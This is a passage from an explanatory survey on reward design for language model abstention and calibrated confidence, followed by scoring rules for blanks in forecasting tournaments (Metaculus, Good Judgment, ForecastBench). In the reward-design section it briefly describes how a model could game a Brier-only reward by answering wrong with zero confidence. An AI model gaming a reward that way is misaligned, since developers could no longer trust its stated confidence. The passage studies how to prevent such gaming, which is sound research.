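*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives each question its own reward for abstaining, to try to prevent collapse in models that search for information. The researchers estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly, multiply it by a "courage" factor of at most 1, and set the reward to one minus the result. The reward is therefore small on questions that the model can usually answer. They adjust it during training whenever the model abstains too much or too little. The outcome depends on the accuracy of the initial estimates and on a target for abstention that the developer has to choose.

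### Rewarding accuracy and stated confidence together

A developer can avoid the choice between answering and abstaining during training. The model always answers and also states its confidence, and a program applies the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

*o* − (*q* − *o*)²

where *q* is the stated confidence, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. This is twice the score that comes from averaging an error-penalty exam over all thresholds.

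The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

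The log score doesn't work in the same way, because its penalty has no limit.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier term alone | Correctness and Brier term | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If a model reports its confidence honestly, the log score gives it a higher score for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for one with a 60% chance of being right.

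The reward is still weak near zero, where *p*² is almost flat, so a model gains little from raising its chance of answering a very hard question correctly from 1% to 5%. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. With double weight on correctness, the expected reward becomes *p* + *p*², which rises even at zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model would get questions it couldn't answer reliably. The calibration errors below are in percentage points.

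| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics, correctness and Brier term | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy on the trained tasks. Most of the improvement came from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of only 9 points even without that analysis.

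The training transferred only partially to other tasks, where an error of 21 points is too large for a 90% threshold to be very reliable. A separate model trained to judge the answers was also competitive on the trained tasks. In mathematics, it matched the calibration error of 10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Che and colleagues tried the double-weight version on the same mixture of trivia that had caused the collapse. They read the model's confidence from its internal activity instead of asking the model to state it. During training, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The model always answers in this design, so it keeps producing the answers it learns from.

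### One model per penalty, one for all, or a threshold afterwards

Training a separate model for each penalty is costly, and a developer may not know which penalties users will need. A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient, but attempts to train one have mostly had disappointing results, including Moon's trials with small models.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew a random threshold for every training example, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. Qwen3-4B learned to abstain more, but the stated threshold had almost no effect on its behavior. It abstained on some questions even at a threshold of 0%, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and so often scored below a model trained in the ordinary way.

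Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success on mathematics with penalties drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall.

That result suggests that the problem is how much reward a model can get without using the number in the prompt. If it ignores the number, its expected reward is the same as under the average penalty, so learning one moderate level of caution gets it much of the available reward. To gain the rest, it has to learn a more complicated rule. GRPO can also weaken the training signal. Terven and colleagues point out that if every reply in a group is an answer rather than an abstention, changing the threshold on their *p* − *t* scale changes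 every reward by the same amount. The differences from the group average stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group.

Confidence training needs only one model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with Damani and colleagues' method, then applied the threshold for each penalty to the model's stated confidence. The table gives the total score per 100 mathematics problems.

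| *L* | One confidence model with a threshold | Separate model for each penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 88 |
| 1 | 80 | 81 |
| 2 | 69 | 74 |
| 5 | 52 | 56 |
| 10 | 17 | 35 |

The separate models did better than the confidence model whenever errors were penalized, and much better when the penalty was 10. At that penalty, the confidence model answered only 45% of the problems while the separate model answered 66%, and the two got almost the same share wrong.

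However, the researchers applied the thresholds to the stated confidence without converting it into a realistic chance of being right. The confidence model's results at thresholds of 67% and 83% were almost identical, so it seldom stated a confidence between them. Under a penalty of 10, the model would have scored about 23 instead of 17 with the 83% threshold. Converting the stated confidence might therefore have closed part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

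After random thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues also switched to stated confidence. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model may abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On hard mathematics problems, the improvement was 0.81 on a logarithmic scale for their small model and 0.21 for GPT-5. Each improvement is relative to the model's own starting ratio, so the small model didn't necessarily make fewer errors. On SimpleQA, which was unlike its training data, the small model had a calibration error similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer answers. This can happen if a model usually states low confidence.

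When there is a single known penalty, training for it has given the best results so far, provided that coverage doesn't collapse. If the penalty varies between users, a single confidence model is more flexible and uses fewer resources. Training a model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt is the least reliable of the three approaches.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

In an October 2026 study, Terven and colleagues asked whether a developer should retrain the answering model at all. They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. In one approach, they trained the model itself to answer or abstain, with rewards on their *p* − *t* scale. They tried four variants and ran each one three times.

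In the other approach, the original model answered every question, and a filter released or withheld each answer. The simple filter converted the model's confidence into a probability, as Moon's program did. The learned filter was a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 right and wrong answers.

The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. Always abstaining scores zero.

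| | TriviaQA: score per question | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score per question | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned filter | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

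On TriviaQA, the learned filter answered more questions than the simple filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. All three of its training runs beat the simple filter. Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the prompt alone, but its results varied so much between runs that the researchers couldn't tell which variant was best. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the best-scoring variant's coverage by only 2 percentage points and had a similar effect on a control model whose training reward had ignored the stated threshold.

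The comparison was unequal because the learned filter trained on 2,000 questions and each reinforcement-learning run on 504, although a filter run took about a third of the time. The researchers also graded answers by exact wording. One of them reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong. Correcting those labels barely changed the filter's lead on TriviaQA, but the grading errors may also have affected training.

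None of the methods beat constant abstention on NQ-Open, a set of questions typed into Google. All the training and the conversion of confidence into probabilities had been done on TriviaQA. The learned filter still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on NQ-Open, but only 57% of the answers it released were right, below even the lower threshold. But training can transfer between closely related question sets. Mohamadi and colleagues report that models trained on one collection of medical exam questions showed the same trade-off on another. A developer should test a trained model or filter on the questions its users will ask, and check that it scores above zero at the penalty that matters to them.

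### Use in released models

None of these studies reports that a developer used a three-valued or confidence-based reward in a released model. Researchers at Meta and ByteDance worked on two of them, but the results come from small experimental models. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the makers of frontier reasoning models don't document their reward functions. GPT-5-mini declines most SimpleQA questions, which suggests that some part of its training favoured abstention, but OpenAI could have used example replies or human preferences rather than such a reward.

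Ravikumar argues that such training methods will remain isolated as long as the main benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. In Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with the three-valued reward than with the two-valued one, so a developer who adopted it could expect to fall in any accuracy ranking.

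## Scoring the questions a forecaster leaves blank

A proper scoring rule gives people in forecasting tournaments a reason to be honest, but only on the questions they forecast. Few people have time to forecast every question, so organisers must decide how to score blanks, and their decision affects which questions people answer.

### When answering beats a blank

If the organisers add up scores over a fixed list of questions and give *b* points for a blank, a forecaster should answer when they expect an honest forecast to earn more than *b*. The value of *b* doesn't affect which probability is best to report, because anyone who answers gives up the same *b* points whatever probability they report.

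Organisers who average only the answered questions also treat each blank, perhaps without meaning to, as if it had earned the forecaster's own average. If a forecaster has averaged *A* over *m* questions, a score of *s* on one more question changes the average to (*mA* + *s*)/(*m* + 1), which is higher than *A* only if *s* is higher than *A*. The best forecasters therefore have reason to skip the most questions.

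With the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecast of *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who believes that one event is 95% likely and another 60% likely therefore expects losses of 0.0475 and 0.24, which average about 0.144. Skipping the second question cuts the average to 0.0475, even though the forecaster knows no more than before and the organisers get one fewer forecast.

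### Comparing forecasts with chance

One repair is to treat a blank as a forecast of 50%, which loses 0.25 whatever happens. In the example, skipping the second question now gives an average of about 0.149, slightly worse than answering both. In general, answering improves the expected loss by

0.25 − *p*(1 − *p*) = (*p* − ½)²

This is never negative, so skipping never helps.

Organisers can get the same ranking by subtracting each loss from 0.25 and giving zero for a blank. Metaculus's Baseline score works similarly but uses a log score, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The forecaster in the example would expect about 71 points from the first question and 3 from the second.

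Those figures also show the weakness of the repair. Nearly all the points come from the question with the more obvious answer, so a forecaster can collect more by finding others like it. In the Metaculus post *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain imagines adding five questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Everyone who answered would earn about 100 Baseline points on each, so someone with 1,200 points from 30 ordinary questions would rise to 1,700 without showing any more skill. Metaculus still uses Baseline totals for one leaderboard, which it designed to reward people who forecast many questions.

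### Comparing forecasts with other people's

The other repair is to give zero for a blank and score each answer by how much it beats the crowd. Suppose a forecaster believes *p* and can see that the crowd says *q*. By the forecaster's own reckoning, the crowd's expected loss is the same as if the forecaster had misreported *p* as *q*:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The second term is zero for an honest forecast, so the forecaster's expected gain over the crowd from answering is (*p* − *q*)². This is zero if the forecaster agrees with the crowd and positive otherwise.

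The next table adds a crowd forecast to each question in the example.

| Question | Belief | Crowd | Expected gain over 50% | Expected gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 95% | 93% | 0.2025 | 0.0004 |
| Second event | 60% | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Sunrise tomorrow | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.2490 | 0 |

The question the forecaster wanted to skip is now the most valuable of the three. Easy questions earn almost nothing because everyone gets them right. In Sylvain's example, the five sunrise questions add nothing to a total scored relative to other forecasters.

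#### Copying the crowd

Whether copying the crowd improves a forecaster's score depends on how the organisers define the comparison. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if a rule compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others' scores, copying the average forecast is never worse than leaving the question blank, and is better whenever the others disagree.

Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the subject, copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two lose 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the copier loses 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the first two lose an average of 0.20 and the copier loses 0.16. The copier loses 0.04 less than their average either way, because averaging the forecasts cancels some of their errors.

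Comparing each score with the median score removes this gain. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, the person with the median forecast also has the median score, so anyone who copies that forecast gets zero.

Sempere and Lawsen argue that when many people copy forecasts, the crowd responds more slowly to news, because copiers seldom update.

#### When the crowd's forecast is hidden

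The guarantee that answering never hurts holds only if forecasters can see the crowd's forecast and use it in making their own. A forecaster who can't see it may reasonably expect the others to know more.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a company will miss a deadline, and so puts the probability at 50%. They expect that better-informed people have already settled on either 10% or 90%, and they trust whichever number it is. The crowd's expected loss is then 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.25, so answering loses 0.16 on average relative to the crowd. Any answer other than 50% would make the expected loss larger, so the forecaster's best honest choice is to leave the question blank.

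Skipping a question because others probably know more is desirable if the organisers want to find out who knows what. It is less so if they need a forecast and nobody turns out to be better informed. Forecasters have to guess how much the others know, and those who underrate their own knowledge will skip questions on which they could have helped.

#### Looking for weak crowds

Forecasters can still be strategic under this rule by looking for questions on which the crowd is badly wrong. They have less reason to correct small errors, as in Sempere's example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. Changing a forecast from 3% to near zero matters in practice, but improves the score by only 0.0009 on the Brier scale used here. Answering would therefore hurt a forecaster ranked by average gain and help one ranked by total gain only slightly, probably not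 enough to justify the time.

Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, replied that the incentive to forecast where one can improve the crowd's forecast "is exactly what we want". He conceded that edge cases like the dam exist, but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem than which questions they picked.

The reply is convincing for totals, because moving from an easy question to a neglected one both raises a forecaster's score and makes the crowd's forecast more accurate. It is weaker for averages, which give people a reason to leave small errors alone. The choice between the Brier and log scores also matters in the dam example. Under the Brier score, correcting 3% to zero is worth about a 44th as much as moving from 40% to 60% on the second event in the table. Under the log score, it is worth more than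 a third as much, about 3 points against 8 on Metaculus's scale. Organisers can also give important questions more weight, and Sempere reports trying this in some experiments.

Comparative scores can also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, because a rival's gain is their loss. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money. They also point out that someone could open extra accounts and enter bad forecasts to make their main account look better.

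### Metaculus's tournament rules

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked forecasters in new tournaments by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for every question they didn't forecast. The peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Metaculus averages this score over time, counting zero for the days before a forecaster's first forecast and keeping each forecast in force until they change it.

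Prize money is proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool, in which forecaster B is as good as forecaster A but joins halfway through.

| Forecaster | Peer score per question while forecasting | Total | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
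| A | +40 | 1,200 | $762 |
| B | +40 | 600 | $190 |
| C | +10 | 300 | $48 |
| D | −20 | −600 | $0 |
| E | −50 | −1,500 | $0 |

B has half of A's total and, because the total is squared, a quarter of A's prize. Leaving questions blank therefore greatly reduces a good forecaster's prize, even though each blank lowers the total only by the points the forecaster could have earned on it.

Squaring also rewards risk slightly. If a forecaster has a total of *T* and scores *s* on the next question, the squared total is *T*² + 2*Ts* + *s*². The middle term rewards honest forecasts, but the last term grows with the size of *s*, whether *s* is a gain or a loss. An even chance of winning or losing 30 points is worth the same as a certain gain of about 0.75 points to someone with 600 points, and about 12 points to someone with 30. Metaculus therefore describes the method as "essentially proper" for tournaments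 with enough independent questions. Forecasters far below zero have the weakest incentive to be honest, since they lose no money if their scores fall further.

#### The earlier coverage multiplier

Between 2021 and 2024, Metaculus used a rule that compared each forecast with the median and treated a blank as the median forecast, worth zero. Metaculus (2022) explains that it then calculated each person's "take", which set their share of the prize pool, as

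take = coverage × e^(total score)

The coverage multiplier made copying the median profitable. In a tournament with 20 questions, leaving one blank cut a forecaster's coverage from 100% to 95% and their take by a twentieth. Copying the median on that question scored zero, as a blank did, but kept coverage at 100%. Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the median on every question would have come first in one tournament and won around 15% of the money.

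To prevent this, Metaculus began hiding the median for a period after each question opened, and counted coverage only during that period. In its worked example with a $1,000 pool, a bot that waited for the median won $68 when coverage counted throughout and nothing when it counted only during the hidden period. A bot could instead enter 50% during the hidden period and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of the time a question was open would have left such a bot in the bottom half.

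The exponential also gave forecasters who wanted the highest expected take a reason to exaggerate. On a single question, it made the take proportional to the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome divided by the median probability. Suppose the median is 50% and a forecaster believes 60%. Reporting 60% gives an expected take of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, but reporting 100% gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Honest reporting was best for someone who cared about the logarithm of their take, as in the betting theory behind the rule.

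Large differences in total score also made prizes very unequal, and a single user sometimes won more than 90% of the pool. When Sylvain applied both rules to past tournaments, the winner's average share fell from 41% under the old rule to 21% under the new one, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. Someone who answered half the questions would keep about 39% of their prize under the old rule and about 25% under the new one.

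Hidden periods remain in use. They are still necessary because the crowd's forecast usually has a positive peer score, so a forecaster can gain points by copying it once it becomes visible.

#### Medals for people who answer fewer questions

Metaculus also awards medals to people who forecast accurately on a limited number of questions, which a simple total would not reward. Metaculus reports that, in its trials, ranking by average peer score favored people who had been extremely lucky on fewer than five questions. When it then required at least 30 questions, nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. When it raised or lowered the minimum, the number of questions the winners had answered rose or fell too.

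Metaculus previously added imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone had at least 40. The current rule, in its *Medals FAQ*, divides the sum of a person's peer scores by their total coverage, and treats any coverage below 30 full questions as 30. Someone who averages +60 on 10 questions therefore ties with someone who averages +20 on 30.

Below 30 questions, a blank is worth zero, so any answer with a positive expected score helps. Above 30, a blank is worth the forecaster's own average, so someone averaging +20 has a reason to skip a question on which they expect +5. Metaculus has acknowledged the problem and suggested letting people exclude a question from their average if they declare this before their first forecast on it.

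### Good Judgment's rules

The Good Judgment Project won a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran between 2011 and 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project scored its volunteers. It calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open and carried the latest forecast forward when a forecaster didn't update it. For days before a forecaster's first forecast, and for every day of a question they skipped, it filled in the average score of the active forecasters in the same group.

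A blank therefore scored the same as an average performance, so volunteers gained by answering whenever they expected to do better than average. The project separately encouraged participation by giving a $150 or $250 gift certificate to everyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season.

Good Judgment Open, the related public platform, compares forecasters with the median instead. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives its formula as of that year. For each day on which a person had an active forecast, the platform subtracted the median of all forecasters' Brier scores from that person's score. It averaged these differences and multiplied the result by the participation rate, the share of the question's duration for which the person had a forecast. Lower scores were better, and a blank scored zero.

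Carrying forecasts forward makes answering riskier. Suppose someone enters 60% and forgets the question, then news moves the crowd to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the forgotten forecast loses 0.36 for each remaining day, while a forecast of 5% loses 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters on the platform couldn't withdraw a forecast. People short of time might therefore leave a question blank even if they could beat the crowd on the first day.

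Schuler and colleagues object to the value of blank days for another reason. In their example, two people give a 25% chance to an event that happens, one on both of two days and the other only on the second. The earlier forecaster gets the worse score, although forecasting is harder further in advance. They propose giving missing days the worst possible Brier score and weighting later errors more heavily. A 50% forecast would then always beat a blank by a wide margin. But it already beats a blank that gets a loss slightly above 0.25, so the larger penalty mainly punishes people for not forecasting, and some of the extra forecasts it attracts would be guesses of 50%.

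### How an early ending can reward a false forecast

Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open's formula is not proper, because of how it counts days when a question ends early. If a question planned for a year ends after two weeks, someone who forecast throughout those two weeks gets a participation rate of 100%, so those days count far more than they would have if the question had stayed open all year.

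Their example is an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of the year. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question stays open until the end of the year. A forecaster reports *r* for the first two weeks and, if the question is still open, 0% for the remaining 50 weeks.

- If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole life, and the loss is (1 − *r*)².
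- If it doesn't, those weeks are only 2/52 of the question's life, and the loss is (2/52)*r*².

The expected loss is

0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*r*²

The expected loss is lowest when *r* is about 74%. Honestly reporting 10% gives an expected loss of about 0.081, while reporting 74% gives about 0.026. Comparing the forecaster with the median makes no difference, because the forecaster can't control the median.

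More generally, if the forecaster believes *p* and the early period is a share *w* of the question's planned life, the best report is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

As *w* shrinks, the best report approaches 100%, however unlikely the event is. Sempere and Lawsen calculate a best report of 99.86% for a 1% chance of something happening on the first day of a two-year question. They left out a factor. With the factor included, the formula gives 88%, which is still far above 1%.

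Fixing each day's weight in advance solves this problem. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 in both cases, and the expected loss becomes (2/52) × [0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9*r*²], which is lowest when the forecaster reports the honest 10%. Metaculus does this by giving everyone zero for the days between an early ending and the planned closing date. However, people who correctly predict an early event then get a small score, which confuses new users enough that Metaculus explains it in its FAQ.

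There is little evidence that the fault has changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high. That fits the incentive, but ordinary overestimation would look the same. They don't think forecasters responded to the incentive deliberately, and suggest that people may learn from the scores they receive.

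The fault could also affect research findings. The Good Judgment Project improved its crowd forecasts by pushing them towards 0% or 100% (extremizing). In an example from Sempere and Lawsen, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open and can't happen later. Under the faulty rule, raising the early forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.15, though a proper rule would penalise it. They guess that the effect on the project's results was small. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, told them that it had pointed out the fault during the IARPA tournaments but other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that its professional forecasters use a platform with a proper rule.

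### Prizes for the top places

Even a proper rule with a sensible value for blanks can fail if people care about their rank instead of their score. Metaculus ran a prediction contest for 2024 that added up peer scores but paid fixed prizes to the top five, from $1,000 down to $200. Metaculus warned in the announcement that these prizes, unlike those in its other tournaments, didn't align with proper scoring.

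When a forecaster cares only about coming first, a risky forecast can be worth making even if it lowers their expected score. Someone in tenth place with one question left gains nothing by leaving it blank for a score of zero, and may do better to answer boldly even if they know little about the subject. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) describes a model in which forecasters who compete for rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The paper gives Kaggle's annual contest to predict US college basketball results as a real example.

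Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament to estimate the size of the incentive. A perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution of every outcome, competed against 30 others on five questions about quantities. When forecasting honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting one was much smaller.

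In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. Unskilled forecasters also reached the top five more often than the honest skilled forecasters, through luck.

Organisers can reduce the incentive by using more questions or by holding a lottery that gives people tickets based on their scores. If each extra point earns the same number of tickets, people maximise their chance of winning by maximising their expected score. Roesch reports that Cultivate Labs tried lotteries and found them somewhat helpful. Lotteries don't remove the reputation that comes with a high rank. Good Judgment Open, for instance, has offered people in the top 2% with more than 100 forecasts a chance to become "superforecasters",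 a title that can help a career.

### Why the best forecaster may not win

Luck can decide a tournament even if everyone answers every question and reports what they believe. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters. The true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The forecasters' typical errors ranged from almost nothing for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst, and each estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low.

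In a contest between two forecasters, one whose typical error was 10 points beat one whose typical error was 15 points 78% of the time. But in a contest among 300, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecaster never won.

Aldous explains this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and loses exactly 25 points in total. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random expects to lose 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who says 30% or 70% expects to lose 29, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With hundreds of such people in the tournament, a few will be lucky enough to lose only about 23. The best forecasters can't get this lucky because they all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score.

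The result depends on some of the forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous set the typical errors to range from 15 to 45 points, more accurate people won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. In the model, people's errors are also independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them would get a lucky combination.

The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that a tournament can identify a skilled group even if its winner is partly lucky. The project chose its elite forecasters from the top 2% of earlier seasons. In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of 139 of them with those of 430 other volunteers on 136 questions, with both groups working in teams. The elite group's average Brier score was 23% lower, although the group was smaller. The project hadn't assigned people to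 the groups at random, and many of the elite forecasters had more experience, so choosing people by their earlier rankings may not explain the whole difference. But if those rankings had been mostly luck, the advantage would probably have been much smaller.

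## Ranking forecasters who answered different questions

Peer scores and similar rules set the score for a skipped question in advance. An analyst who studies a finished tournament may instead have to rank forecasters who answered different but overlapping sets of questions. The missing answers are rarely random, because people skip questions that look hard, join late or run out of time.

Suppose a tournament has 30 easy questions and 30 hard ones. The stronger forecaster has a better Brier score than the weaker one on both kinds, but answered mostly hard questions. A prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes, gave a probability for each of the 60 questions.

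| | Easy answered | Average loss | Hard answered | Average loss | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger forecaster | 10 | 0.04 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Weaker forecaster | 30 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| Market | 30 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.22 | 0.135 |

The weaker forecaster has the better raw average because three quarters of their questions were easy. The next table shows how the forecasters compare under several corrections, assuming each forecaster scored the same on every question of a given kind. Lower scores are better throughout.

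| Method | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.160 | 0.105 |
| Average on the 20 questions both answered | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| Average after subtracting the market's loss | −0.0175 | 0.0125 |
| Skill and difficulty estimated together | −0.015 | 0.015 |
| Blanks filled with the market's forecast | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Blanks filled with 50% | 0.190 | 0.153 |

Every correction except the last, which fills blanks with 50%, puts the stronger forecaster first. Filling blanks gives the stronger forecaster a penalty of 0.25 on each of the 20 easy questions they skipped, where their own answers would have lost only 0.04. It barely affects the weaker forecaster, who skipped hard questions and would have lost 0.24 on each by answering.

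### Comparing pairs on shared questions

During the pandemic, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths in the United States from many research teams. The teams covered different weeks, states and horizons. Forecasting four weeks ahead is much harder than one week ahead. A baseline model that assumed deaths would stay at their latest level had about twice the error at four weeks as at one.

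Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe how to compare such records.

1. For each pair of forecasters, keep only the forecasts that both made.
2. Average each forecaster's scores on these, and divide one average by the other.
3. Take the geometric mean of a forecaster's ratios against all the others. For two ratios, this is the square root of their product.
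4. Divide the result by the baseline's own result, so that the baseline scores 1.

In the example, the stronger forecaster's ratio is 0.80 against the weaker one and 0.90 against the market, which gives a geometric mean of 0.85. With the market as the baseline, the final scores are 0.86 for the stronger forecaster and 1.20 for the weaker one.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks using relative scores. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, came first with a score of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline after adjusting for difficulty.

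The method requires forecasters to have answered enough of the same questions. Bosse and colleagues advise including only forecasters who made at least half of the possible forecasts, since any two who made more than half must have some in common. The Hub also required a minimum level of participation, and the model with the fewest forecasts in the comparison made 62% as many as the baseline. Changing the minimum made little difference to the rankings, but Cramer and colleagues concede that it may exclude valuable methods that teams applied to only a few states or weeks.

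A ratio of averages also gives the most weight to questions with large errors, such as those about the deadliest weeks. Counting wins avoids this. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, gives a system one point for beating another on a question and half a point for a tie, then fits a Bradley–Terry rating to convert the results into each system's chance of beating a neutral opponent. But a count of wins ignores how large they are. In a 2026 contest on Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of bots on 64% of the questions, yet the two teams' average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

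Pairwise comparison assumes that a forecaster's advantage on the shared questions would also hold on the questions they skipped.

### Subtracting each question's difficulty

AI developers release models months apart, so two models may have no questions in common. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, originally ranked forecasters by raw Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this stopped working once forecasters answered different sets of questions, so they now adjust each score for the difficulty of its questions.

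Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the benchmark's public code and describes how the main leaderboard scores these questions.

1. Subtract the market's squared error from the forecaster's squared error on each question, using the market price on the day forecasts were due.
2. Average the differences.
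3. Add the market's average squared error over all the questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.
4. Convert the result to a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √score).

The superforecasters, an elite group of human forecasters, had an average difference of −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6. A perfect score is 100, and always forecasting 50% would score 50 without the adjustment.

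The other half of the questions come from datasets, such as economic statistics, and have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each loss as the sum of one number for the question and one for the forecaster. The overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores.

A system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and any missing forecast counts as 50%. Filling blanks with 50% reversed the ranking in the worked example, but the 95% rule limits the effect. If a system skips 5% of the market questions, and the market got all of those almost exactly right, the system's score worsens by about 0.0125, which is still most of the superforecasters' 0.0173 lead over the market.

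Leaving a market question blank rarely makes sense, because most systems can copy the price they are shown. That price is ten days older than the one used for scoring. By Dominus's figures, the average penalty for copying it is about 0.008 per question, compared with about 0.17 for a blank.

#### Does the adjustment work?

Dominus cites simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The simulations support the method, though the organisation that ran them also designed it.

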